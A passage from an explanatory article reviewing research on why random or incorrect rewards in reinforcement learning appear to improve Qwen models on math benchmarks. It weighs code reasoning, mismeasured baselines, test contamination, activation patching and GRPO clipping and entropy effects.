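| Incorrect | 28.1% | 57.0% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
| Random | 94.2% | 57.5% | 48.2% | 10.2% |
| Format | 96.7% | 55.3% | 50.7% | 1.5% |

Accurate rewards moved this model away from code, as Shao and colleagues found. The results from spurious rewards are harder to fit into their account. Incorrect rewards cut the use of code by more than two thirds and random rewards slightly increased it, yet the two runs ended within a point of each other on MATH-500. The run with format rewards also gained 14.5 points while writing more code, which Qwen2.5-7B is supposed to be bad at. On the puzzles, incorrect rewards halved the use of code and the score fell to zero.

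The random-reward gain of 16.7 points is surprising because Shao and colleagues saw no clear gain from random rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, but the two groups used different algorithms and format rewards. Either way, the share of answers containing code does not predict how much the model improves.

Wu and colleagues counted code in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers on two sets of logic tasks, chosen because noisy rewards had helped the model there. None of its answers used code before training, and at most 0.8% did afterwards. Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Code reasoning can't explain a gain in a model that doesn't write code, so if these results hold up, spurious rewards must be able to strengthen other habits too. Shao and colleagues allow for this. In 2025 they described code reasoning as a case study and not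 a complete explanation, and the 2026 abstract keeps the phrase "case study".

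## Did the models get better at mathematics, or did the tests mislead?

Code reasoning explains only part of the effect of spurious rewards on Qwen models. Under two other explanations, the models may not have become any better at mathematics. Researchers may have measured the untrained models badly, so that almost any training looked effective. Or the models may have seen the test questions during pretraining, so that training only made them more likely to recall answers they already knew.

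### One model with several starting scores

Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues measured the same model at 16.9%. Both groups then trained it using GRPO with correct rewards, and it reached 78.5% in the first paper and 76.0% in the second. The final scores are close, but the first paper's gain is 29.1 points and the second's is 59.1.

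Luck can't explain a gap of that size. For their own GRPO runs, Kou and colleagues list 200 of the 500 problems with eight answers to each, which gives a standard error of under three points. Their results for other base models show how much a starting score depends on the prompt. They tested each model with the prompt from its own training run, so a base model that appears in two runs has two starting scores. General-Reasoner and Open-Reasoner-Zero in the table are open projects that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models.

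| Base model | Training run | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Kou and colleagues' own GRPO | 41.2% | 84.1% | +42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | General-Reasoner | 71.2% | 79.0% | +7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 10.8% | 91.4% | +80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek's fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 35.8% | 89.5% | +53.7 |

General-Reasoner gained far less than the other Qwen3-4B run, mostly because its starting score was 30 points higher. The two trained models finished only five points apart.

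The prompt matters this much because base models are trained mostly on ordinary documents, while instruction tuning teaches a model how to respond to a chat template. A chat template is the text that chat software puts around a question. It marks the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's, and often includes a standing instruction. When a base model gets a question in this format, it may repeat itself, continue past the answer, or never state an answer in a form the checker can read.

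In *Reasoning or Memorization*, a group at Fudan University measured the effect. They tested Qwen and Llama models with and without the official chat template, scoring either one greedy answer (always taking the most probable token) or the average of 16 sampled answers. Both Qwen base models scored much lower with the template. The group then plotted the untrained model's greedy score without the template as a reference line on their training curves. In their reading, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gains from training largely brought it up to the score it already had before training when prompted without the template.

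Kou and colleagues blame the template for the 10.8% but don't explain the 16.9%, which is probably due in part to temperature. They sampled base models at temperature 1.0, which means drawing each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Suppose a model gives 0.2% of its probability at every step to tokens that would derail the solution. Over 500 tokens, its chance of avoiding them all is $0.998^{500}$, or about 37%, whereas greedy decoding would never pick one. Reinforcement learning usually concentrates a model's probabilities on fewer tokens, so a trained model loses less accuracy at this temperature, which makes the measured gain larger.

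### What a prompt can do without training

Latin filler text, used as a prompt, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points, to 68.8%, which gives another way to judge the gains from training. The text came from `\lipsum`, a LaTeX command that prints meaningless placeholder paragraphs. Shao and colleagues reported that it beat every existing prompt they compared it with, including Qwen's default.

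Nobody has explained why adding a page of filler works. It might make the input look less like a chat and more like the documents the model learned from.

The next table shows the gains after 300 steps of training, relative to three different starting scores for the same untrained model. The first starting score was measured with the default prompt, the second with each answer made to begin with the sentence about Python, and the third with the filler text.

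| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% (default) | Gain over 64.4% (Python sentence) | Gain over 68.8% (filler text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.1 | +9.7 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.1 | +7.7 |
| Incorrect | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.1 | +4.7 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.4 | +2.0 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.2 | −5.6 |

Compared with the untrained model's score with filler text, training with random rewards adds 2.0 points, about the standard error of a single score, and training with format rewards results in a lower score. Training with correct rewards still adds 9.7 points, a third of its original gain. This comparison somewhat favors the untrained model, because the team presumably chose the filler text for its high score on MATH-500, while the trained models were scored with the ordinary prompt. Searching for each trained model's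 best prompt might have raised those scores too.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem across several papers. They checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including the ones on spurious rewards and one-example training, and three that reward a model for its own confidence. They compared each paper's reported starting scores with those in Qwen's official releases or in Sober Reasoning, a standardised evaluation. Most of the starting scores were well below these references. In quite a few cases, the reported score after reinforcement learning was lower than the same model's reference score before it.

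Chandak and colleagues list ordinary remedies: the right answer format, better code for extracting the answer, the recommended temperature, the same limit on answer length, and few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the question. Qwen's official figures use few-shot prompting, and they concede that it isn't entirely fair to hold a trained model to that standard if it answered without examples. But they argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat an improvement that requires no training.

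This is a strong objection to the size of the reported gains, but it does much less to explain why they differ between model families. OLMo 2 7B started at 9.0%, which left plenty of room for training to fix formatting mistakes, but the format reward did not improve its score. Spurious Rewards also reports that its results held across several prompts.

Oertell and colleagues (2025) went further and doubted the effect itself. According to Chen and colleagues, their critique attributes the reported gains to evaluation artefacts and to heuristics in the training algorithm (clipping is one such heuristic). In Oertell and colleagues' experiments, training on random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

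Other groups' results partly support these findings. The Fudan group repeated the runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the original set-up and saw clear gains from random and incorrect rewards. But Wu et al. and Shao et al. got conflicting results from random rewards on Qwen2.5-7B. So more than one laboratory has found the effect, but it seems to depend on details of the set-up that probably wouldn't matter for a real improvement in reasoning.

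### Reciting the test questions

One MATH-500 question asks for how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. The answer is 7, because $n$ must divide 24, which has seven divisors greater than 1. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, the Fudan group gave Qwen2.5-7B only the first 40% of the question, which breaks off after "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is". Many questions could start that way, but the model wrote out the rest of the real one word for word and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same opening, made up a multiple-choice question about divisors and answered that instead.

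The group ran this test on every question in six collections, without a chat template and with greedy decoding, and counted how often the model reproduced the missing text exactly. These are the results when the model saw the first 60% of each question:

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
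| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen2.5 models produce no exact completions on the AIME 2025 questions or this edition of LiveMathBench, both of which are newer than the models. It is hard to see how a model could reproduce the last two fifths of more than half the questions in MATH-500 unless those questions were in its training data.

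A model can guess some endings, though, because exam questions often finish with stock phrases. Given 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of AIME 2025 exactly, or five questions it had never seen, and Llama completed 10%. Given 60%, none of the three models guessed any, so the figures in the table are much safer evidence.

The group also checked whether the text that the model wrote contained the right final answer, since a model can recite a question without knowing its answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right answer 53.6% of the time and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. Of the MATH-500 questions that Qwen recited exactly, it answered at most 98% correctly. A rate that high would suggest that it remembered the solutions, but it assumes that all of Qwen's correct answers came from those questions. Some surely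 came from questions that it reproduced with a word or two changed, so the true rate is lower by an unknown amount.

The group noticed that these answers often contained coherent working, and sometimes valid Python that was never run. They take this as a sign that the training data included the problems with detailed solutions. That would link contamination to code reasoning, since a model that had learned solutions containing code would write code when it recalled them.

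Given only 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 63.8% of the answers right, compared with the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured with whole questions. The scoring for the partial questions was more lenient, because the answer only had to appear somewhere in the text. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the apparent learning in the first experiments was the model recovering an ability it already had.

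The results for the two AIME exams fit this account. Random and incorrect rewards had helped on the 2024 exam but barely on the 2025 exam. In the recitation test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed six of the 30 questions from 2024 and none from 2025.

Recall doesn't easily explain all of the gains from correct rewards. Qwen2.5-7B recited 21.2% of the questions in MATH-500, and correct rewards raised its score by 30.2 points in Wu and colleagues' runs. Even if training had turned every recited question from wrong to right, nine points of the gain would remain unexplained. This bound is rough because only exact matches counted as recited, and the model may remember solutions to questions it can't recite perfectly.

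### Arithmetic that nobody had published

To find out what rewards do when recall can't help, the Fudan group wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, a collection they call RandomCalculation. Each problem combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in 1 to 20 additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. One of the five-step problems is

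$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

The bracket is 5 − 42,875 = −42,870. Dividing 94/6 by that gives a tiny negative number, and subtracting it from 2,025 + 6,561 gives 8586.00036544592.

The usual reward of 1 or 0 fails on such problems because the model hardly ever gets every decimal right. The group therefore used a graded reward, with $a$ for the model's answer, $b$ for the correct one and $\epsilon$ for a small constant that prevents division by zero:

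$$r = 1 - 0.5 \cdot \min(|a - b|,\, 1) - 0.5 \cdot \min\left(\frac{|a - b|}{|b| + \epsilon},\, 1\right)$$

In the example, an answer of 8586 earns almost 1. An answer of 8580 is off by more than 1, so it loses all of the first half, but it still earns about 0.5 because its relative error is tiny. An answer of 4293, half the true value, earns 0.25.

The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. To set a ceiling, they sampled 16 answers to each problem from the model before this training, took the highest reward for each problem, and averaged these rewards. They call the result Max@16, a version of pass@16 for graded rewards. Pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

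With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed this ceiling. Random and incorrect rewards produced small, unsteady gains at best, and most of these disappeared in the ten-step runs. The group attributes these gains to the model learning the answer format. The inverted reward, which rewards every answer except the correct one, quickly ruined the model's performance. The rewards ranked similarly for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but that model didn't pass its own ceiling even with correct rewards.

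The run with correct rewards is some of the best evidence that training can improve a model's mathematics. The model's typical answer after training was better than the best of 16 answers it gave before, on problems that no one had previously written down. A better prompt or a memorized solution would not easily produce that improvement. The skill is narrow, however. The group's explanation is that the model could already do single steps of arithmetic accurately and learned to stay accurate over longer chains of steps.

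The group also draws the stronger conclusion that contamination must have caused the gains from spurious rewards. They argue that if Qwen's strength in mathematics explained those gains, the same rewards should also have worked on clean problems, but they did not.

The argument depends on a weak assumption, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is strong at RandomCalculation. A model can be good at competition problems but poor at ten-step calculations with long decimals, and RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in difficulty as well as in being new. If spurious rewards help only on tasks that a model already solves fairly often, they would fail on RandomCalculation whether or not MATH-500 had leaked into the training data. The comparison between rewards is also slightly uneven, because the correct reward gave graded feedback on how close each answer was.

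Finally, the group compared the text of the answers before and after training. ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much wording two texts share in the same order, was 0.601 on MATH-500 after training with random rewards but only 0.251 on ten-step arithmetic. The group took the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign that the model was retrieving the same remembered answers. This is weak support for contamination, because two attempts at a long calculation will share little text once a single digit differs, regardless of how the model learned arithmetic.

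### Looking for memories inside the network

If spurious rewards make Qwen2.5-Math recall answers, the change should be visible in the network. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the base model with versions that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. They first repeated the recitation test on other models and found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but none in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B. For the rest of the study, they treated any test question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked.

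Their first measure was perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token of an answer, after the question and the earlier tokens. The perplexity of an answer of $T$ tokens is then

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every token 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Yan and colleagues tracked perplexity over 150 steps of training on incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen became better at predicting the correct answers, whose perplexity fell, but worse at predicting the full text, whose perplexity rose. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, which they use as the clean control, perplexity stayed high for Qwen too.

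They call this divergence the "Perplexity Paradox" and attribute it to a shortcut from the question to a stored answer. The contrast with LiveMathBench is persuasive evidence for this, because a model that had merely become readier to state a final answer should have shown some of the same drop there. However, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found in *LaRA* that measures based on token probabilities become unreliable signs of contamination after reinforcement learning, although they studied leaks into the reinforcement-learning data rather than the pretraining data.

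Yan and colleagues then tried to find where the shortcut is in the network. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each position. Earlier research links the feed-forward part to stored facts. The researchers used a technique called activation patching: they ran the base model while replacing the internal values at one layer with those of the trained model, and counted how many questions the base model answered correctly.

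Patching the feed-forward parts restored many more correct answers than patching attention did. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20, then dropped abruptly at layer 21. A second measure, how much the model's predictions change when a layer's weights are replaced with uninformative ones, peaked at layers 21 and 22. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers reshape the model's internal state to use it. They also report that scaling selected neurons in this circuit up or down can increase or suppress the gains on contaminated tests without harming general reasoning.

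That last result is the most important because it comes from changing the supposed cause and observing the effect. The patching evidence is less specific. It shows where training made a difference on questions the model got wrong before and right afterwards, but a model can start getting a question right because it stopped repeating itself, switched to code or put its answer in a box. Calling all such questions leaked assumes much of what the study sets out to show.

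The comparison with Llama doesn't help much either. Spurious rewards hardly improved Llama, so patching had few new correct answers to restore and was almost certain not to find a memory circuit.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved a little on LiveMathBench under spurious rewards, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. Shao and colleagues' explanation could therefore still partly hold on clean tests, although Yan and colleagues favour recall as the explanation for the gains on MATH-500.

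### Gains on puzzles that had not leaked

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu and colleagues dispute the contamination account. They propose that spurious rewards work when a model is already good at a task, as measured by pass@k, whether or not the test has leaked. MATH-500 can't separate the two explanations for Qwen, because Qwen is good at the problems and can also recite them. So they looked for tasks that a model handles well but has not seen.

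They found two in KOR-Bench, a collection of reasoning problems that supply their own rules. The Operation questions define new mathematical operations, and the Counterfactual ones ask for reasoning from premises that contradict the real world. In the recitation test, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B showed signs of having seen these questions, and neither reproduced any Operation question exactly, even when given 80% of its text. Both models scored high on pass@k.

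Wu and colleagues trained the models on puzzles from a different collection, SynLogic, and then tested them on KOR-Bench and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks that they classify as unfamiliar to both models. For the MATH-500 test, they trained the models on mathematics problems instead. The table gives the starting score and the change in points for each reward.

| Model and test | Before | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Format |
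|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | +15.6 | +8.8 | +9.6 | +8.4 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | 86.4% | +2.4 | +0.8 | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | +6.1 | −5.7 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama, BIG-Bench Hard | 38.6% | +10.5 | −6.5 | −8.4 | −2.2 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | +55.2 | +26.4 | +33.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2% | +62.4 | +13.6 | −4.4 | +4.4 |
| Qwen, BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2% | +17.5 | −12.5 | −14.9 | −0.8 |

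The most important result is in the first row, where Llama, which supposedly doesn't respond to spurious rewards, gained 8.4 to 9.6 points from each of the three on questions it had not seen. KOR-Bench scores move in steps of 0.4 points, consistent with 250 questions per category, so each score has a standard error of about three points and chance could explain part of any single gain. But the close agreement among the three runs makes the gains harder to dismiss, and it suggests that they had little to do with what each reward measured.

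Qwen's gains on Operation were even larger. Spurious rewards can therefore work without test contamination, at least on this task.

However, the case depends heavily on Operation. Counterfactual, the other task meant to be both familiar and clean, gave mixed results. Llama started at 86.4% and had little room to improve, while Qwen gained 13.6 points from random rewards and lost 4.4 from incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues also state their conclusion too broadly when they say that contamination is not the underlying cause. Their results show that something else can produce such gains, but not how much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500 came from that and how much from recall. They themselves classify MATH-500 as both familiar to Qwen and potentially contaminated.

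Qwen2.5-7B could solve many Operation questions at least once in several tries but scored only 27.2% with one try per question. A model that answers unreliably would show this pattern, so here too, training may have made the model's answers more reliable without improving its reasoning. Wu and colleagues would probably not object, since they expect spurious rewards to activate abilities the model already has.

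### Random rewards in a distilled Llama and in QwQ

Chen and colleagues offered a second reply in December 2025. They trained models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters from the Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ families on random rewards, and found gains in a distilled Llama and QwQ-32B as well as in Qwen-Math. (A distilled model has been fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a stronger model.) They conclude that contamination alone can't explain the gains and propose that the effect depends on how often a model is already right, because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers in a stronger model.

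These runs can't rule out contamination, because they again relied mainly on MATH-500. Plain Llama 3.1 8B recited very little of that test, but the distilled version also learned from its teacher's solutions, which could have passed on answers if the teacher had seen the questions. Even so, the Llama gain is better evidence than the QwQ-32B gain. QwQ-32B descends from Qwen2.5-32B, as Kou and colleagues note in their survey of where reasoning models come from, and two smaller Qwen2.5 models had already recited large parts of the test.

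The runs undermine the simpler claim that only Qwen-Math models respond to random rewards. The distilled Llama and QwQ had also both learned to write long reasoning before the random rewards began. Such models are less likely than base models to have trouble with the chat template, so a badly measured starting score is a less obvious explanation for their gains.

A cleaner test uses a model whose training data are public and questions that did not exist when it was trained. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using OLMo 2 and synthetic arithmetic problems. They still found gains from random rewards in some runs, so leaked test questions cannot be the whole explanation.

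## How can a random reward push a model in any direction?

Code reasoning, leaked test questions and low starting scores help explain why a Qwen model scores higher once training has changed it, but not how random rewards can change it in a useful direction. GRPO turns random rewards into updates that cancel on average.

In a group of 16 answers where the coin rewards 8, each rewarded answer gets an advantage of +1 and each of the others gets −1. Before the flips, every answer is equally likely to get either, whatever it contains, so its expected advantage is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the coin rewards only 4 of the 16, each answer has a one-in-four chance of +1.732 and a three-in-four chance of −0.577, so its expected advantage is still zero.

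Coin-flip rewards do not, on average, favor a model's common habits, because the coin penalizes answers with a given habit as often as it rewards them. In slides from May 2025, Shao and colleagues call the opposite view intuitive but inaccurate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes code in about two thirds of its answers, so answers with code get most of the random rewards, but also most of the penalties. If 10 of 16 answers contain code, the coin on average rewards 5 of them and penalizes 5, and it rewards 3 of the 6 plain-language answers and penalizes 3. Likewise, a model that is usually right gets most of its rewards, and most of its penalties, for correct answers.

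But the pushes cancel only on average. In one group, the coin might reward 7 of the 10 answers with code, and the model would then write slightly more code. Another group should push it back. The puzzle is why these pushes added up to a gain of 21.4 points.

### The four cases of the clipped objective

Shao and colleagues look for the missing direction in GRPO's clip. What happens to a token depends on the sign of its advantage and on whether its probability ratio (new over old) lies inside the allowed band, which runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in their experiments:

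| Advantage | Ratio | Term in the objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | below 1.2 | advantage × ratio | raises the token's probability |
| Positive | above 1.2 | advantage × 1.2, a constant | zero |
| Negative | above 0.8 | advantage × ratio | lowers the token's probability |
| Negative | below 0.8 | advantage × 0.8, a constant | zero |

(The combined formula in the 2025 paper has the wrong inequality for a negative advantage with a ratio above 0.8, but the derivation leading up to it is right.)

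Under coin flips, a token is as likely to sit in a rewarded answer as in an unrewarded one. While its ratio is inside the band, both gradients survive and cancel. Above 1.2 only the downward gradient survives, and below 0.8 only the upward one does. Writing $\rho$ for the ratio, the expected gradient for a sampled token is

$$\mu \cdot \begin{cases} +\nabla_\theta\, \rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\nabla_\theta\, \rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

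where $\mu$ is the chance of a positive advantage times its average size, or 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 when the coin rewards 8 of 16. The derivation assumes that a token's ratio is independent of its own answer's reward. That is reasonable if all 16 answers to a question serve in the same one of the eight updates, because their rewards have not yet influenced the model.

Clipping gives random rewards an expected direction because it pulls a token back towards its old probability once the token has moved more than 20% away. This pull alone doesn't favour the model's existing habits, so Shao and colleagues also compare a token with an old probability of 0.85 to one with 0.02. The likely token's upper edge is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so its own clip can never push it down. The unlikely token's band runs from 0.016 to 0.024, so it reaches the upper edge after rising by only 0.004.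 They conclude that clipping holds unlikely tokens down while likely ones can grow, which concentrates the model on what it already tends to do.

The idea comes from the developers of DAPO, the GRPO variant that Wu and colleagues used. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the developers argue that the upper clip restricts unlikely tokens too much, and they propose raising it. But they were training with correct rewards, which repeatedly push up a good but rare token while the clip limits its rise. Random rewards don't push tokens up steadily, so there is no such rise for the clip to limit.

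### Does a push towards likely answers follow?

The comparison of the two tokens leaves out what happens to the alternatives. If one token has probability 0.85, the others share 0.15, and their bands are narrow. Suppose there is only one alternative, with a band from 0.12 to 0.18. It leaves the band as soon as the likely token drops below 0.82 or rises above 0.88, and its own clipping bias then moves the likely token as well:

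| Likely token's probability now | Its ratio | Alternative's ratio | Effect of clipping on the likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.71 | 2.67 | up, through both tokens |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.67 | up, through the alternative |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.87 | none |
| 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.53 | down, through the alternative |

Clipping on the likely token never pushes its probability down, but clipping on the alternative does. The expected push is back towards 0.85 from either side. The only asymmetry is that the pull is stronger once the likely token's probability falls below 0.68, which does not amount to a general push towards likely answers.

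The old probability also changes during training. After eight updates, the algorithm samples new rollouts and uses the current model as the new reference. Clipping therefore pulls the model back towards where it was when the latest rollouts were sampled, not towards the habits it got from pretraining. This should slow the model's movement without favouring any direction.

This example has two tokens and no network. In a real model, the tokens share billions of weights, and a bias could arise in ways the example doesn't capture. Shao and colleagues have some evidence of such a bias. The average probability that the model gave to its own sampled tokens rose during training with the clip and stayed roughly constant without it.

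Confidence can also rise without clipping. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, analyzed updates with no clipping term and found that rewarding a model's own samples tends to raise its confidence in them. This effect requires a positive reward, and coin flips make half the advantages negative, so it should largely cancel too.

### Removing the clip

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards without clipping. They disabled the clip in three ways:

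- They deleted it from the loss calculation.
- They raised the mini-batch to 1,024 rollouts, so that each round of sampling led to a single update.
- They sampled only 8 questions at a time, or 128 rollouts, which also led to a single update.

Clipping has no effect when there is only one update per round. In the run with clipping, the model gained about 21 points and wrote more code. None of the runs without clipping reproduced this in 650 steps.

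Further runs with several random seeds gave more mixed results. The model improved consistently with the clip on. Without it, there was no meaningful improvement on average, but results differed among the three methods. Scores stayed within a narrow range in the runs with adjusted batch sizes. They varied enormously in the runs with the clip deleted from the loss, some of which reached high accuracy.

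Only the runs with the clip deleted from the loss are a fair comparison. The other two methods make one update per step instead of eight, so their 650 steps contain about as many updates as 81 ordinary steps. Any process that depends on the number of updates, including chance, would look slower in those two methods' runs. When the clip was deleted from the loss, the results became unpredictable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the clip causes the gain.

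Oertell, Zhan and colleagues changed the algorithm instead. Under RLOO and REBEL, two alternatives to GRPO, performance stayed flat with random rewards and rose only with correct ones. Under GRPO and its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, performance with random rewards could rise or fall considerably. The researchers also tried a bandit problem, a simple choice among options that involves no language. GRPO drifted towards options that were already likely, while REINFORCE, the basic method that GRPO builds on, did not.

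The bandit result is the best support for a built-in preference for likely choices, though it doesn't by itself show that clipping is the cause. The flat results for RLOO are weaker evidence, because RLOO may push the model less. In its standard form, RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When the coin rewards 8 of 16 answers, RLOO's advantages are ±0.53 and GRPO's are ±1. Oertell and colleagues also used a different training set and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the one in *Spurious Rewards*. Smaller advantages and a lower learning rate would keep a model close to its starting point even if its movements were random.

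### Chen and colleagues' rebuttal

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues rejected the clipping explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same questions with nearly all the same settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The average was about 0.1%, or about four tokens in an answer of 4,096 tokens, the longest the model can write.

For an answer of that length, they then compared the size of the ordinary, unclipped term in the objective with the size of the correction that the upper clip makes to it. By their bound, the unclipped term is at least 17.15 times as large on average. They conclude that clipping can't provide a meaningful learning signal.

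The ratio compares magnitudes and ignores direction, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Under random rewards the unclipped term is large but averages to zero, so a much smaller term could matter more if it always pointed the same way. If each update adds random movement of size 17 and a steady push of size 1, then after $n$ updates the random part is typically about $17\sqrt{n}$ and the steady part is $n$. The steady part overtakes the random one after 289 updates, and a 300-step run has 2,400 updates.

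The bound also treats the learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ as the size of a step in the model's log-probabilities. In training, the learning rate scales changes to billions of weights, and the resulting change in a probability can be quite different. The case analysis above is a better reason to doubt that clipping drives the gain, because it shows that the correction does not consistently push the model towards likely answers.

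The experiments are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation. In repeated runs by Chen and colleagues, accuracy sometimes fell with the clip and often rose without it. They also tightened the clip from 0.2 to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each setting. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% on MATH-500 at every setting. If clipping produced the gain, a tighter clip should have changed the final accuracy or the number of runs that succeeded.

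The two groups' results therefore conflict. Shao and colleagues saw consistent gains with clipping and none on average without it, while Chen and colleagues saw mixed results with clipping and frequent gains without it. Chen and colleagues write that one difference is the prompt, because theirs included an instruction to put the final answer in a box and the one in *Spurious Rewards* did not. But Shao and colleagues describe their default as Qwen's official prompt, which includes that instruction. The groups may also have used different training software, and results this sensitive to chance can differ between laboratories for no identifiable reason.

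Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation when they revised their paper two months later. Both papers have since passed peer review, Chen and colleagues' at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations and Shao and colleagues' at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

### What clipping does to entropy

Chen and colleagues do think that clipping has an effect, but on policy entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers:

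$$H = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

A model that splits evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.693 (using natural logarithms). One that splits 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.325, and one that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero.

Entropy fell steadily when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on random rewards with clipping, and rose without clipping. An approximation by Cui and colleagues (2025) predicts no change in either case. Under this approximation, entropy falls when rewards go mainly to answers the model already favors, but random rewards are unrelated to what the model favors. The approximation leaves out clipping and a smaller effect of the noise itself.

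Random training can lower or raise a model's entropy, depending on the probabilities it starts with. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and training shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's) by 1, up or down with equal probability. A model that starts at 50–50 ends at 73–27 either way, so its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.582. A model that starts at 90–10 ends at about 96–4 or 77–23, with entropies of 0.166 and 0.542. The average is 0.354, higher than the 0.325 it started with.

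Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When there are two possible answers, noise raises entropy on average if the likelier answer has a probability above 0.824 and lowers it otherwise. They estimated the equivalent quantity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B by sampling 64 answers to each of 500 training questions. For 358 of the questions, the model's distribution over answers was lopsided enough for noise to raise its entropy, which fits the rise in entropy they observed without clipping.

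The clip can reverse the effect by limiting large relative changes. Suppose that it kept the 10% answer in the example between 8% and 12%, and that the answer ended at either edge with equal chance. The entropies would be 0.279 and 0.367, which average 0.323, slightly below the starting value. This example is only rough, because the real clip pulls tokens back without strictly keeping them within the band, but it shows how unbiased noise can make a model more certain.

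Chen and colleagues argue in their rebuttal that clipping affects too few tokens to guide learning, yet their experiments suggest that it affects enough to reverse the trend in entropy. If so, its rarity is not a strong argument against it having other effects on the model's answers. A few tokens can matter a great deal when they determine, for example, whether an answer starts with a program or with words.

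### Why greater certainty is not the same as greater accuracy

Making a model give its most common answer more often helps only on questions where that answer is right. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, and on the other four it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its expected score is 6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.8 out of 10. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets the first six right and the other four wrong, for a score of 6.

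Now suppose four of the questions are easier and six are harder. The expected score falls from 4.2 before training to 4 afterwards. The same loss of entropy raises the score by 12 percentage points in the earlier example and lowers it by 2 in this one.

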